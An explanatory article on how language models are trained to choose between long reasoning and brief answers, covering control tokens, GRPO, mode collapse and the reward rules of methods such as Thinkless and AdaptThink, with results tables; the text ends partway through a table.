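# How a language model learns when to reason at length and when to answer briefly

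## Long reasoning, short answers and how a choice is trained

Adaptive reasoning is a language model's ability to reason at length before answering some questions and to answer others almost at once. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in the simplest form of adaptive reasoning, the first token of the response determines how long it reasons. This is called the control token. One control token commits the model to a long stretch of written reasoning (the long mode), and another commits it to a brief answer (the short mode). In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to train a small model to choose between the two modes. Several later papers compare their own methods with this one.

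### What long reasoning costs

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its answer, such as trial calculations, checks and abandoned attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a model to write such traces with hardly any guidance on their content. The model had to place its reasoning between two tags and its answer after them, and it was rewarded for following this format and answering correctly. During training, its responses grew steadily longer, reaching thousands of tokens, and the model wrote "wait" more and more often when it went back over a step. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

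All this text takes time and money, because the model computes its tokens one after another. In a sample usage record from *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, 312 of the 348 output tokens were used for thinking, and Anthropic charges for all 348. A reasoning model can therefore cost more to use even if its price per token is lower, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes.

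Some reasoning is plainly wasted. In Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average on questions such as the capital of Australia, which all of them got right. The pattern is similar on harder questions. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that in five reasoning models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had committed to its final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that traces from six models averaged 8,281 tokens, with about 64% of a trace coming after the point where accuracy peaked. Both percentages rest on hindsight, and a model in the middle of a trace has no marker showing that the useful part is over.

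Whether a reasoning trace is worth the extra computation depends on the question, and researchers often use four test sets to show this. GSM8K contains 1,319 grade-school word problems. MATH-500 contains 500 competition math problems. AIME is a harder American competition with 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and researchers use it to test whether habits learned on math carry over to other subjects.

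Fang and colleagues compared a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a concise one, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, on three of these sets. Both models have 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Test set | Reasoning model: accuracy | Reasoning model: tokens per response | Concise model: accuracy | Concise model: tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 1,919 | 85.7% | 447 |
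| MATH-500 | 86.1% | 5,675 | 76.0% | 721 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 18,063 | 11.3% | 1,128 |

The reasoning model wrote four times as much on the easy problems and did slightly worse, but on AIME it wrote sixteen times as much and solved more than twice as many problems.

These two models differ in more than the length of their answers, however. A fairer comparison comes from a later step of the same work, in which Fang and colleagues taught one model to write in both styles on demand. With the largest of their training sets, this model scored 82.5% on GSM8K in the long mode, using 2,363 tokens, and 82.0% in the short mode, using 441. On AIME it scored 30.7% in the long mode and 8.0% in the short mode. The concise model's advantage on easy problems therefore probably came from its training. Long reasoning improved accuracy very little on GSM8K but a great deal on AIME, and an adaptive model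 could exploit this difference.

### Penalties, routers and a model that chooses

The most direct way to save tokens is to penalise length during training. A trainer can, for instance, multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor slightly below one for every token in the response. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, object that this kind of discount applies equally to easy and difficult questions, although difficult ones need more tokens. Better designs reduce this problem. The penalty in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) compares the length of a correct response only with other responses to the same question, and it never grows so large that a wrong answer earns more than a long correct one. Even a crude penalty can do well. In *DLER* (2025), NVIDIA cut responses off at a length limit and attributed the loss of accuracy that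 others had seen to poor optimisation. With better optimisation, its models wrote over 70% less and were more accurate than all earlier baselines. Length penalties are therefore a serious option, but a model trained with them still writes a reasoning trace for every question, even if the trace is shorter.

A router is a separate program that sends each question to one of several models, avoiding a reasoning trace where it can. In the best-known example, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a fast model answers most questions and a deeper reasoning model takes the harder ones. The router chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a router usually needs labelled examples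 and that keeping several models in service is expensive. A router also judges each question without information about how well the answering model can handle it. When Fang and colleagues used a model of 7 billion parameters as a router, it sent only 47% of the AIME problems to the reasoning model. The combined system got 16.7% right, against 28% for the reasoning model alone.

The remaining option is to let one model choose its own mode. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 card that it planned to merge its models into one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes a chat model, GPT-5.1 Instant, that could decide when to think, although a router still distributed queries among the models. Anthropic's Claude models also decide for each request whether to think and how much. But *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026)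 describes the routing in commercial services as a black box, and the detailed evidence on how to train a model to make this choice comes from smaller, open models.

Xu and colleagues tested all these approaches on the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model and averaged the results over MATH-500 and two years of AIME. Compared with reasoning at length on every question, a length penalty called O1-Pruner lost 4.2 points of accuracy and used 13% fewer tokens. A router, RouteLLM, lost 4.3 points and used 25% fewer. Thinkless lost 1.5 points and used 33% fewer, while AdaptThink, another method that trains one model to choose, gained 0.9 points and used 38% fewer. These results favour training one model to choose, but less strongly than they appear to, because Xu and colleagues were presenting their own method in the same family and the one length penalty they tested was not DLER.

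### Learning from answers that a program can check

Training a model to choose usually takes two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer shows the model finished responses and raises the probability of each token in them. This is called distillation when another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the responses. The reasoning model in the table above learned its style this way, from about 800,000 high-quality examples. Thinkless uses a further round of distillation to teach the model both modes and the control token for each. Kim and colleagues observe that the model can then write in either style but still has to learn when to use each.

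The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and a program compares the final answer with the known solution and assigns a numerical reward. This works well for mathematics, where a program can extract the answer from the end of the response, and for code, where it can run tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, adds that such rewards apply only where someone can check the output objectively, and that even there they capture a narrow notion of quality. For example, they don't account for length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer in 50 tokens gets the same reward as a correct answer in 2,000, so a reward based only on correctness gives the model no incentive to be brief.

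Most work on adaptive reasoning uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), to update the model based on rewards. "Policy" is the standard term for the model viewed as a probability distribution over possible responses to a question.

The trainer begins by sampling several responses to one question from the current model. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts for the same question form a group. DeepSeek sampled 64 for each question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, while Fang and colleagues sampled 8. A program then gives every rollout its reward. Next the trainer works out how much better or worse each rollout did than the group as a whole. This difference is the advantage. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts, it is

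$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

Finally, the trainer adjusts the model's parameters. Each token in a rollout becomes slightly more probable, given the text before it, if the rollout's advantage is positive, and slightly less probable if the advantage is negative.

Subtracting the mean matters because a reward means little unless we know what reward to expect. A correct answer gives no new information if the model always gets the question right, but it is worth reinforcing if the model nearly always gets it wrong. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, typically trained a second network of about the same size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network needed. To keep updates small, GRPO limits how far a change in a token's probability can count in one update and penalizes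 the model for drifting away from a stored reference copy of itself.

Suppose the model samples eight rollouts for a question, all in the long mode, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If six are right and two are wrong, the mean reward is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. Each right rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each wrong one has −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The trainer makes the tokens of the right responses more likely and those of the wrong responses less likely, with a push three times as strong for each wrong response. On a harder question, with two right and six wrong, the mean is −0.5, so each right response has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If all eight are right, the mean is 1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

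The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With four right answers and four wrong ones, the standard deviation is 1 and the division changes nothing. With seven right and one wrong, it is about 0.66, and the advantage of the wrong answer grows from −1.75 to about −2.65. The division therefore gives extra influence to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Fang and colleagues left it out because they feared this bias, as their training questions varied widely in difficulty.

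GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether it carries a decisive step or is a comma, and this includes the control token that sets the mode. In the group of six right and two wrong, all eight rollouts begin with the same control token. The right ones push it up by a total of 6 × 0.5 = 3 and the wrong ones push it down by 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the two cancel if every rollout counts equally. The model learns something about reasoning well in the long mode, but nothing about whether the short mode would have been enough, because no rollout in the group used it.

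### Mode collapse

Training can compare the two modes within a group of responses only if the model still samples both. In adaptive reasoning, mode collapse means that the model loses one of them during training and answers every question in the same style. Fang and colleagues saw this when they trained their model with standard GRPO. Within 120 updates, the number of long responses had fallen below ten out of the 1,024 sampled for each update (eight for each of 128 questions). They attributed the collapse to the weak and uneven training signal that reaches the control token. Kassenaar and colleagues stress that a slight advantage for one mode grows, because the model samples that mode more often and training then reinforces it more often, until the other mode disappears.

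A model has collapsed only if its long share, the fraction of questions it answers in the long mode, stays near zero or near 100% on both easy and hard questions. It can use one mode for a whole test set without having collapsed. The finished Thinkless model, for example, reasoned at length on every AIME problem but on only 13% of GSM8K problems.

Machine-learning researchers also use "mode collapse" for a more general loss of variety, in which a model's outputs become so similar that ten attempts at a question are nearly identical. In this sense, "mode" means a peak in a probability distribution rather than a style of answering. One way to look for this is to measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Kassenaar and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards improves pass@k when k is small, but that the original model's abilities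 still limit it when k is large.

Either problem can occur without the other. A model might answer everything in the short mode but still vary its short answers, or it might keep a sensible split between the modes but write nearly the same trace on each attempt. Accuracy can also hide the loss of a mode. Short answers do about as well as long ones on GSM8K, so a model that had lost its long mode entirely could keep almost its full score there. The loss would show only on harder problems or in a count of the control tokens.

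## The control token and how it comes to govern the response

To see how one token can govern a whole response, let $x$ be the question, $c$ the control token (long or short) and $a$ the rest of the response, and write $P$ for the model's probabilities. Fang and colleagues split the policy into two factors:

$$P(c, a \mid x) = P(c \mid x) \times P(a \mid x, c).$$

The first factor is the probability that the model opens with $c$, given the question. The second is the probability of everything that follows, given the question and the control token. The equation is the ordinary rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, so it holds for any model and any first token. The first token becomes a control because the second factor changes so much with it. Nearly all the probability lies on long traces after one value and on brief answers after the other.

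A single number then sets how often the model reasons at length on a question. Call it $p(x)$, the probability of the long token, and let $A_L(x)$ and $A_S(x)$ be the model's chances of being right in the long and the short mode. Its overall chance of being right is

$$A(x) = p(x)\,A_L(x) + \bigl(1 - p(x)\bigr)\,A_S(x),$$

and its average length is a mixture of the same kind. If training moves $p(x)$ from 0.05 to 0.95, a model that nearly always answered briefly will nearly always reason at length, although no probability further along in the response has changed.

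This works only if the token separates the two styles, which it doesn't always do. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models an already closed thinking section so that they would go straight to the answer. On MATH-500, this cut the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model from 4,100 tokens to 781, but those of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family rose from 3,462 to 3,550. Tan and colleagues suspect that the larger model started reasoning again after the closing tag. Changing the probability of the tag would not have shortened that model's responses.

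Training must also be able to change $p(x)$ without damaging either mode, which is not guaranteed, because the same parameters produce both factors. Kim and colleagues tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B by training only the control token and then forcing the model into each mode. Its average score on three math sets fell only slightly, from 78.6% before training to 77.3% in the long mode and from 43.4% to 42.6% in the short mode.

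Single tokens also seem to steer reasoning in the middle of a trace. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) found that more than 90% of steps beginning with "Wait" were self-corrections. This is only a correlation, since a model may write "Wait" because it was about to correct itself anyway. Researchers can determine whether a control token causes a change in the response by inserting the token themselves and observing what follows.

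### Two new tokens and two teachers

Thinkless starts from a model that reasons at length on everything, so the model has to learn to answer briefly. Fang and colleagues reserved two control tokens, "think" and "short", and collected a long and a short answer to each training question. The long answers came from the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and the short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. They put the matching token in front of each answer and fine-tuned the model on all the answers in a single pass through the data.

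The pairing matters. Each question appears once with each token, so for that question the part of the training loss that concerns the control token is

$$-\log p(x) - \log\bigl(1 - p(x)\bigr),$$

which is smallest at $p(x) = 1/2$. The warm-up therefore teaches the model what each token means and pushes the choice between them towards a coin toss, on easy and hard questions alike. That is a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which needs samples of both modes.

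Fang and colleagues tried three training sets. OpenR1-97K contains only mathematics, OpenThoughts-114K adds science and programming, and OpenThoughts-1M is a much larger collection that includes the other two. After the warm-up, they inserted each control token by hand and measured accuracy and the average number of tokens.

| Training set | Mode | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
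| OpenR1-97K | Long | 29.3% (18,880) | 83.4% (6,780) | 83.8% (3,423) |
| OpenR1-97K | Short | 7.3% (3,023) | 72.1% (1,004) | 79.9% (433) |
| OpenThoughts-114K | Long | 26.0% (17,964) | 82.8% (6,430) | 80.4% (2,427) |
| OpenThoughts-114K | Short | 8.0% (3,807) | 71.4% (1,004) | 78.9% (449) |
| OpenThoughts-1M | Long | 30.7% (18,685) | 83.6% (6,209) | 82.5% (2,363) |
| OpenThoughts-1M | Short | 8.0% (3,977) | 72.8% (989) | 82.0% (441) |

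The control tokens took effect even with the smallest set. On MATH-500, the long mode wrote more than six times as much as the short mode. The separation was weaker on AIME, where the short mode wrote 3,023 to 3,977 tokens, about three times as many as the 1,128 from the teacher it was imitating. This was an early sign that some long reasoning was getting into answers marked as short.

The warm-up also lowered accuracy. The original model scored 86.1% on MATH-500 with 5,675 tokens, while the new long mode scored 2.5 to 3.3 points lower and used more tokens. The short mode scored 3 to 5 points below its teacher, which scored 76.0%. The long mode showed no clear loss on AIME, but the differences there amount to less than one problem in 30. Reinforcement learning did not recover the lost accuracy on MATH-500, where the finished Thinkless model scored 81.8%, or 4.2 points below the original.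 More than half of that gap was probably present after the warm-up, before the model learned to choose between modes.

This loss may come from imitating other models. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own correct answers, its average in the long mode fell only from 78.6% to 78.1%, although Qwen3 already had both modes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that Thinkless starts from, they had to use solutions from elsewhere, and its reported long-mode score on MATH-500 fell from 83.2% to 75.1%. They report the same 75.1% when the model chooses its own mode and answers most questions briefly, so the real loss in the long mode may be smaller.

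Kim and colleagues also didn't require each question to have both a long and a short answer. They drew 20,000 correct answers for each mode, so a question that the model could solve only at length could appear only with the long token. The loss is smallest when $p(x)$ equals the share of a question's examples that carry the long token, so the model's choice of mode can already begin to follow difficulty during the warm-up. The effect was small in Qwen3-8B, which used the long mode on 53.5% of MATH-500 problems and 59.2% of AIME problems after this stage.

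### Tokens the model already has

Adding new tokens requires a change to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) avoids this by following *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used a token that every model of this type already has, the tag that closes the thinking section. The prompt ends with the opening tag. If the model's first token is the closing tag, the thinking section is empty and the final solution comes next. Any other first token begins a reasoning trace.

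The model needs no warm-up because it has already learned to write a tidy solution after the closing tag. Zhang and colleagues compared the two modes in a 7-billion-parameter model, sampling 16 responses in each mode to every MATH-500 problem. The short mode was about as accurate as the long mode on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, and slightly more accurate on the easiest. Without further training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version did less well. Forcing the closing tag cut its MATH-500 accuracy from 80.6% to 67.2% and its response length from 4,887 tokens to 658.

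The drawback is that at the start of training the model almost never writes the closing tag first, and reinforcement learning can't reinforce a response that is never sampled. Zhang and colleagues therefore force the first token to be the closing tag in half of the rollouts and a common opening word, such as "Alright", in the other half. Another method, AutoThink, changes the prompt to produce a mixture of both modes.

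Kim and colleagues used an even less conspicuous signal, the number of line breaks after the opening tag. Qwen3's tokenizer has one token for a single line break, which leads into a reasoning trace, and another for a double break, which leads to an immediate closing tag. In EXAONE 4.0, a model from the South Korean company LG, a double break is two single-break tokens, so the choice between reasoning and closing the tag depends on whether a second one follows the first.

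The marker does not need to have any meaning. Kim and colleagues replaced the line breaks with instruction sentences of 20 to 30 tokens before the opening tag and retrained Qwen3-8B with them.

| Marker | Average accuracy on math | Long share |
|---|---|---|
| One line break or two | 62.0% | 44.8% |
| First sentence | 61.8% | 45.1% |
| Second sentence | 61.5% | 46.3% |

The differences are tiny. The same method worked on a DeepSeek model that had only a long mode, and it worked regardless of what the sentence said. A control token is therefore a label that gets its effect from the examples that followed it in training, although a label the model has already seen in a suitable role, such as the closing tag, needs less of that training.

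*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) instead builds the control token's effect into the network. Its model has two sets of weights, called experts, one for each mode, and the token determines which set processes the response. The two modes then share fewer parameters, so training one should disturb the other less.

### Reasoning as a tool call

Many language models can call tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, by writing a request in a fixed format. In *Switch-Reasoner*, Fang, Fu and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning into such a tool. They worked with Qwen3-VL models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, which take images as well as text. They prompted the models to answer directly if they could do so reliably, and otherwise to call a function named "require_think". The function returns only an instruction to reason first and then answer.

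The policy factors as it does in Thinkless, with the tool call in place of the long token. The decision takes more than one token to write out, but it is fixed as soon as the model begins either an answer or a call. Because the models could already follow such instructions, Fang, Fu and colleagues began training directly with reinforcement learning, using GRPO.

Two rules are meant to keep both modes in use. The first applies to each batch as a whole. If the short mode is more accurate by over two percentage points but makes up less than 20% of the rollouts, long responses earn a reduced reward in the next batch. The same rule applies with the modes reversed. The second rule applies when either mode exceeds 98% of the rollouts, whichever is more accurate.

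The other device applies to single questions. The trainer makes the model attempt each question four times in each mode. If the long mode succeeds at least two more times than the short mode, choosing it earns a bonus of 0.03 and choosing the short mode brings a penalty of 0.03. The rule favours the short mode only if it succeeds at least three times and the long mode succeeds less often. If both modes always succeed, neither choice earns this bonus, so the rule favours the short mode where reasoning does harm but not where it is merely wasteful.

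Fang, Fu and colleagues tested the models on 11 tasks with images, including geometry, charts, locating objects and recognising emotions. They compared these models with others they had trained to use only one mode.

| Model | Training | Average score | Long share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Always long | 70.66 | 100% |
| 4 billion | Always short | 65.02 | 0% |
| 4 billion | Switch-Reasoner | 71.60 | 51.5% |
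| 8 billion | Always long | 71.86 | 100% |
| 8 billion | Always short | 65.83 | 0% |
| 8 billion | Switch-Reasoner | 72.22 | 37.7% |

Switch-Reasoner greatly reduces the amount of reasoning, but its gain in accuracy is doubtful. In mathematics the smaller version scored 67.2, against 71.9 for the model that always reasoned, and it made up the difference on a mixed group that contains six of the 11 tasks. Its lead also depends on the settings. With two or eight forced attempts per mode instead of four, its average fell to about 70.4, slightly below that of the model that always reasoned. A looser test for preferring the short mode cut the share of long responses to 13% and the score to 68.3, while a stricter test raised that share to 82%. The 8-billion-parameter version was less sensitive to the settings, although the looser test lowered its score too.

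### When someone else makes the choice

Users can set Qwen3's mode by writing "/think" or "/no_think" in a message, and the model follows the most recent flag in the conversation (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Developers can also turn thinking off with a setting that places an empty thinking section at the start of the response. In the equation above, the user fixes $c$ and the model supplies only the second factor. By default, Qwen3 reasons even on easy questions.

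Alibaba gave the largest Qwen3 models this switch by fine-tuning a reasoning model on a mixture of responses with and without thinking. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller models learned both modes by distillation from the large ones. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists the switch for the later Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 as well.

How the user expresses the choice can affect how reliably the model follows it. In early experiments for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), flags in the user's message switched modes more reliably than the empty thinking section, so its model uses only the flags. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 63% of AIME 2024 problems with thinking on, using 11,394 tokens, and 24% with it off, using 4,062. That is still a lot of tokens for a mode meant to skip reasoning, and *Thinking Inertia*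 (2026) found visible reasoning in nearly all of Qwen3's answers to open-ended questions with thinking off.

An external router also sets the mode from outside the model, but separately for each question. *HRBench* (2026) distinguishes this from a model that selects its own mode and from one that switches modes partway through. Fang and colleagues compared routers with Thinkless, which uses a learned token to choose the mode. On MATH-500, a random router sent 48% of problems to the reasoning model and scored 76.1%. A 7-billion-parameter model acting as a router sent 25% and scored 79.5%. Thinkless reasoned at length on 52% and scored 81.8%, using slightly fewer tokens than either router. The 7-billion-parameter router did better than Thinkless on GSM8K (85.9% against 84.2%), probably because it could pass easy problems to the original concise model, while Thinkless answered them in a weaker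 copy of that model's style.

An operator can also use a learned control token as a router, by reading the token's probability instead of sampling it and choosing the short mode only above some threshold. Kim and colleagues tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model after the warm-up alone. With a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 62 of the 500 MATH-500 problems briefly and got 93.6% of them right. Its overall accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 83.6% when it always reasoned. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raised the number of brief answers to 155 but reduced overall accuracy to 82.2%. The operator can thus use fewer tokens, at some loss of accuracy, without retraining the model.

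### What the model has to go on

When the model produces the control token, it has read the question but has not yet written any reasoning. Its choice can depend only on its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes the question. If two questions produce nearly the same activations, they get nearly the same $p(x)$, even if one is harder than it looks. Training can at best teach the model to choose the long mode when the gain in accuracy, averaged over all questions with similar activations, is worth the extra tokens.

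The activations do contain much information about difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the activations, using about 4,000 competition problems with known student results. The probes' estimates of difficulty for students had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true values, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Their estimates of the model's own success rate reached only 0.40 to 0.64. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such probes pick up more than the model's uncertainty about its next token.

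A control token needs the weaker of these two signals, because the right mode depends on how well this particular model would do in each. That signal also weakened as the model reasoned more. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the correlation fell from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning level to 0.40 at the highest. Measurement may explain part of the drop, since Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled only five answers per question from this model, and success rates vary less when it gets most questions right. Still, it makes sense that a long trace is harder to predict from the question alone, because there are more steps at which its course can change.

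Tan and colleagues approached the same problem by taking methods for stopping a reasoning trace early and applying them before the trace began. Methods that used the model's internal state usually did better than those that prompted the model to say whether it needed to think. But none was reliable across models and test sets, and with the 7-billion-parameter model even the best one sometimes did worse than choosing at random. Tan and colleagues did not train the models themselves to choose, so reinforcement learning might still do better.

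Fang and colleagues found that the trained Thinkless model's probability of choosing long reasoning was spread smoothly across MATH-500, from near zero for plain calculations to near one for problems with several conditions. They call the policy well calibrated, but these examples show only that it responds to how a problem looks. Kim and colleagues compared the probability of the short token with accuracy in Qwen3-1.7B and found only a weak relationship, which varied between test sets.

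The hardest case is a question that looks easy but isn't. Kim and colleagues give the example of counting the distinct arrangements of the letters of MISSISSIPPI, a problem whose difficulty appears only when one starts to count. Their model chose the short mode and answered 11!, the number of ways to order eleven different letters. In the long mode, it divided by 4! · 4! · 2! to account for the repeated letters and got the correct answer, 34,650.

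Such errors were rare in their test. They made up four of the 62 problems that the model answered briefly at the stricter threshold, and 16 of 155 at the looser one. Kim and colleagues also counted 77 and 73 errors in the opposite direction, where the model reasoned at length and failed although a short answer would have been right. Those two figures are hard to believe because they equal the total number of wrong long answers. That would mean the model never failed the same problem in both modes, but the paper describes a case where it did. The count of 16 may be too high for the same reason, but the rise from four to 16 is what one would expect, since the more questions a model answers briefly, the more of them will be harder than they look.

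## Rewards that prefer a correct short answer

Fang and colleagues use a simple reward to make Thinkless favour the short mode where it works. A correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 1 − γ, and a wrong answer earns −1 in either mode. The brevity bonus γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1, is the extra reward a correct short answer gets over a correct long one. The reward doesn't depend on the number of tokens within a mode, so a correct long response earns the same with 2,000 tokens as with 20,000.

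### How much accuracy a short answer may cost

Let $p_S$ and $p_L$ be the model's chances of being right on a given question in the short and the long mode. Its expected reward in the short mode is

$$p_S \cdot 1 + (1 - p_S)(-1) = 2p_S - 1,$$

and in the long mode it is

$$p_L(1 - \gamma) + (1 - p_L)(-1) = (2 - \gamma)\,p_L - 1.$$

The short mode has the higher expected reward when

$$p_S > \left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\right) p_L .$$

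The right-hand side is the threshold that the short mode has to exceed. Reinforcement learning should make the short token more likely on questions where the short mode exceeds it and less likely elsewhere.

The bar would be lower if wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1. The expected rewards would then be $p_S$ for the short mode and $(1-\gamma)p_L$ for the long mode, so $p_S$ would only have to exceed $(1-\gamma)p_L$. The penalty halves the accuracy that the model may give up, from $\gamma p_L$ to $(\gamma/2)p_L$, because it doubles the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer while the bonus stays the same. In general, if a wrong answer earns $-w$, the model may give up a fraction $\gamma/(1+w)$ of its long-mode accuracy. If the model answers too hastily, a trainer can raise the bar by reducing the bonus or increasing the penalty.

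The reward's definition doesn't set a value for γ, but the code that Fang and colleagues released gives a correct long answer a reward of 0.5 by default. That makes γ 0.5 and the bar three quarters of $p_L$. Three invented questions illustrate the effect.

| Question | Short accuracy | Long accuracy | Bar | Expected reward, short | Expected reward, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both modes reliable | 95% | 98% | 73.5% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
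| Long mode clearly better | 30% | 80% | 60% | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Both nearly hopeless | 4% | 5% | 3.75% | −0.92 | −0.925 |

The model should answer briefly in the first case and reason at length in the second. In the third, the short mode's expected reward is only 0.005 higher, and if short accuracy were 3%, the long mode's would be 0.015 higher. Either difference will rarely affect training. If the model samples four rollouts in each mode, all eight are wrong about 69% of the time, and it then learns nothing from the question. Long traces waste the most tokens on questions the model almost never gets right, and the Thinkless reward gives it almost no incentive to save those tokens.

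With γ at 0.5, the bonus for a correct short answer is so large that, on a question the long mode always solves, the model may switch to short answers that fail almost one time in four. After the warm-up on the largest training set, Thinkless scored 72.8% on MATH-500 in the short mode and 83.6% in the long mode. With those averages, the short mode gets more reward than the long mode if its accuracy is above 62.7%. A model that could not tell one MATH-500 problem from another would therefore get the most reward by answering all of them briefly, and would score almost 11 points lower than in the long mode. With γ at 0.2 the threshold would be 75.2%, and the same model would get the most reward by reasoning at length on all of them. On GSM8K the short mode is above the threshold with either value of γ, and on AIME it is below it with either.

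Fang and colleagues seem to have met this problem in practice. In the notes to their code, they report that this version of the training gives more accurate short responses and leans towards brevity. If that happens, they advise raising the reward for a correct long answer to 0.7 or 0.8 and resuming from the latest saved model. In their own reproduction, they ran 300 updates with γ at 0.5 and then, after seeing how the model behaved, another 180 with γ at 0.2. The resulting model scored 83.6% on MATH-500, against 81.8% for the paper's model, and both reasoned at length on 51% of the problems. On GSM8K it scored 83.7%, half a point lower than the paper's model, and reasoned at length on 7% of the problems instead of 13%. AIME accuracy was identical, with every problem in the long mode.

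### A fixed allowance

Zhang and colleagues began AdaptThink from a different formulation. They wanted as many short answers as possible without any loss of accuracy relative to the original model, which they call the reference. Let $S(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is short and 0 if it is long, let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $R_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's score. The aim is to

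$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[S(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R] \ge \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{ref}}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over questions and responses. Policy updates can't enforce a condition of this kind directly, so Zhang and colleagues turned it into a penalty. They maximised the average of $S(y) + \lambda(R - R_{\text{ref}})$, where λ is the weight on accuracy. Dividing by λ and writing δ for 1/λ gives the advantage of a single response to question $x$:

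$$A(x, y) = \delta\, S(y) + R(x, y) - \bar R_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

The last term is the reference model's average score on the question, which they estimated from 16 responses sampled before training. On average, a short response has an advantage of $\delta + p_S - \bar R_{\text{ref}}$ and a long one has $p_L - \bar R_{\text{ref}}$. The reference score cancels when we compare them, and the short mode wins when

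$$p_S + \delta > p_L .$$

Zhang and colleagues add that $p_S + \delta$ should exceed the reference score, which would matter if training had damaged the long mode. They set δ to 0.05, so the short mode may be up to five percentage points less accurate than the long mode, however accurate the long mode is. This corresponds to λ = 20, which trades one correct answer for 20 short ones.

The following table gives the accuracy that the short mode has to exceed under each rule.

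| Long-mode accuracy | Thinkless, γ = 0.5 | Thinkless, γ = 0.2 | AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 60% | 72% | 75% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 45% | 45% |
| 20% | 15% | 18% | 15% |
| 4% | 3% | 3.6% | no minimum |

With γ at 0.5, the Thinkless rule tolerates many more short-mode errors than AdaptThink on questions that the long mode usually solves. The two rules agree when long-mode accuracy is 20%, and below that AdaptThink is more tolerant. If long reasoning solves a problem 4% of the time and a short answer never does, Thinkless slightly favours the long mode, while AdaptThink favours the short mode, so the model loses its only chance of solving the problem.

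This difference arises because AdaptThink adds δ to the reward for every short response, right or wrong, whereas Thinkless gives its bonus only to correct ones. If AdaptThink did the same, its rule would become $(1+\delta)p_S > p_L$, which is proportional, like Thinkless's. Which rule is better on hard questions depends on the purpose. Someone who pays for every token and needs one quick reply may prefer to avoid using 18,000 tokens for a 4% chance of a correct answer. But the long mode would suit someone who can check answers and try a hundred times, because a 4% chance per attempt then makes at least one success nearly certain.

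Zhang and colleagues tested six values of δ on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows accuracy, with the long share in brackets, and the average change in response length.

| δ | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.0% (100%) | 80.6% (100%) | 29.4% (100%) | |
| 0 | 84.6% (29.6%) | 86.0% (50.0%) | 34.8% (99.8%) | −32.8% |
| 0.01 | 82.4% (44.4%) | 82.4% (33.0%) | 32.5% (80.2%) | −36.1% |
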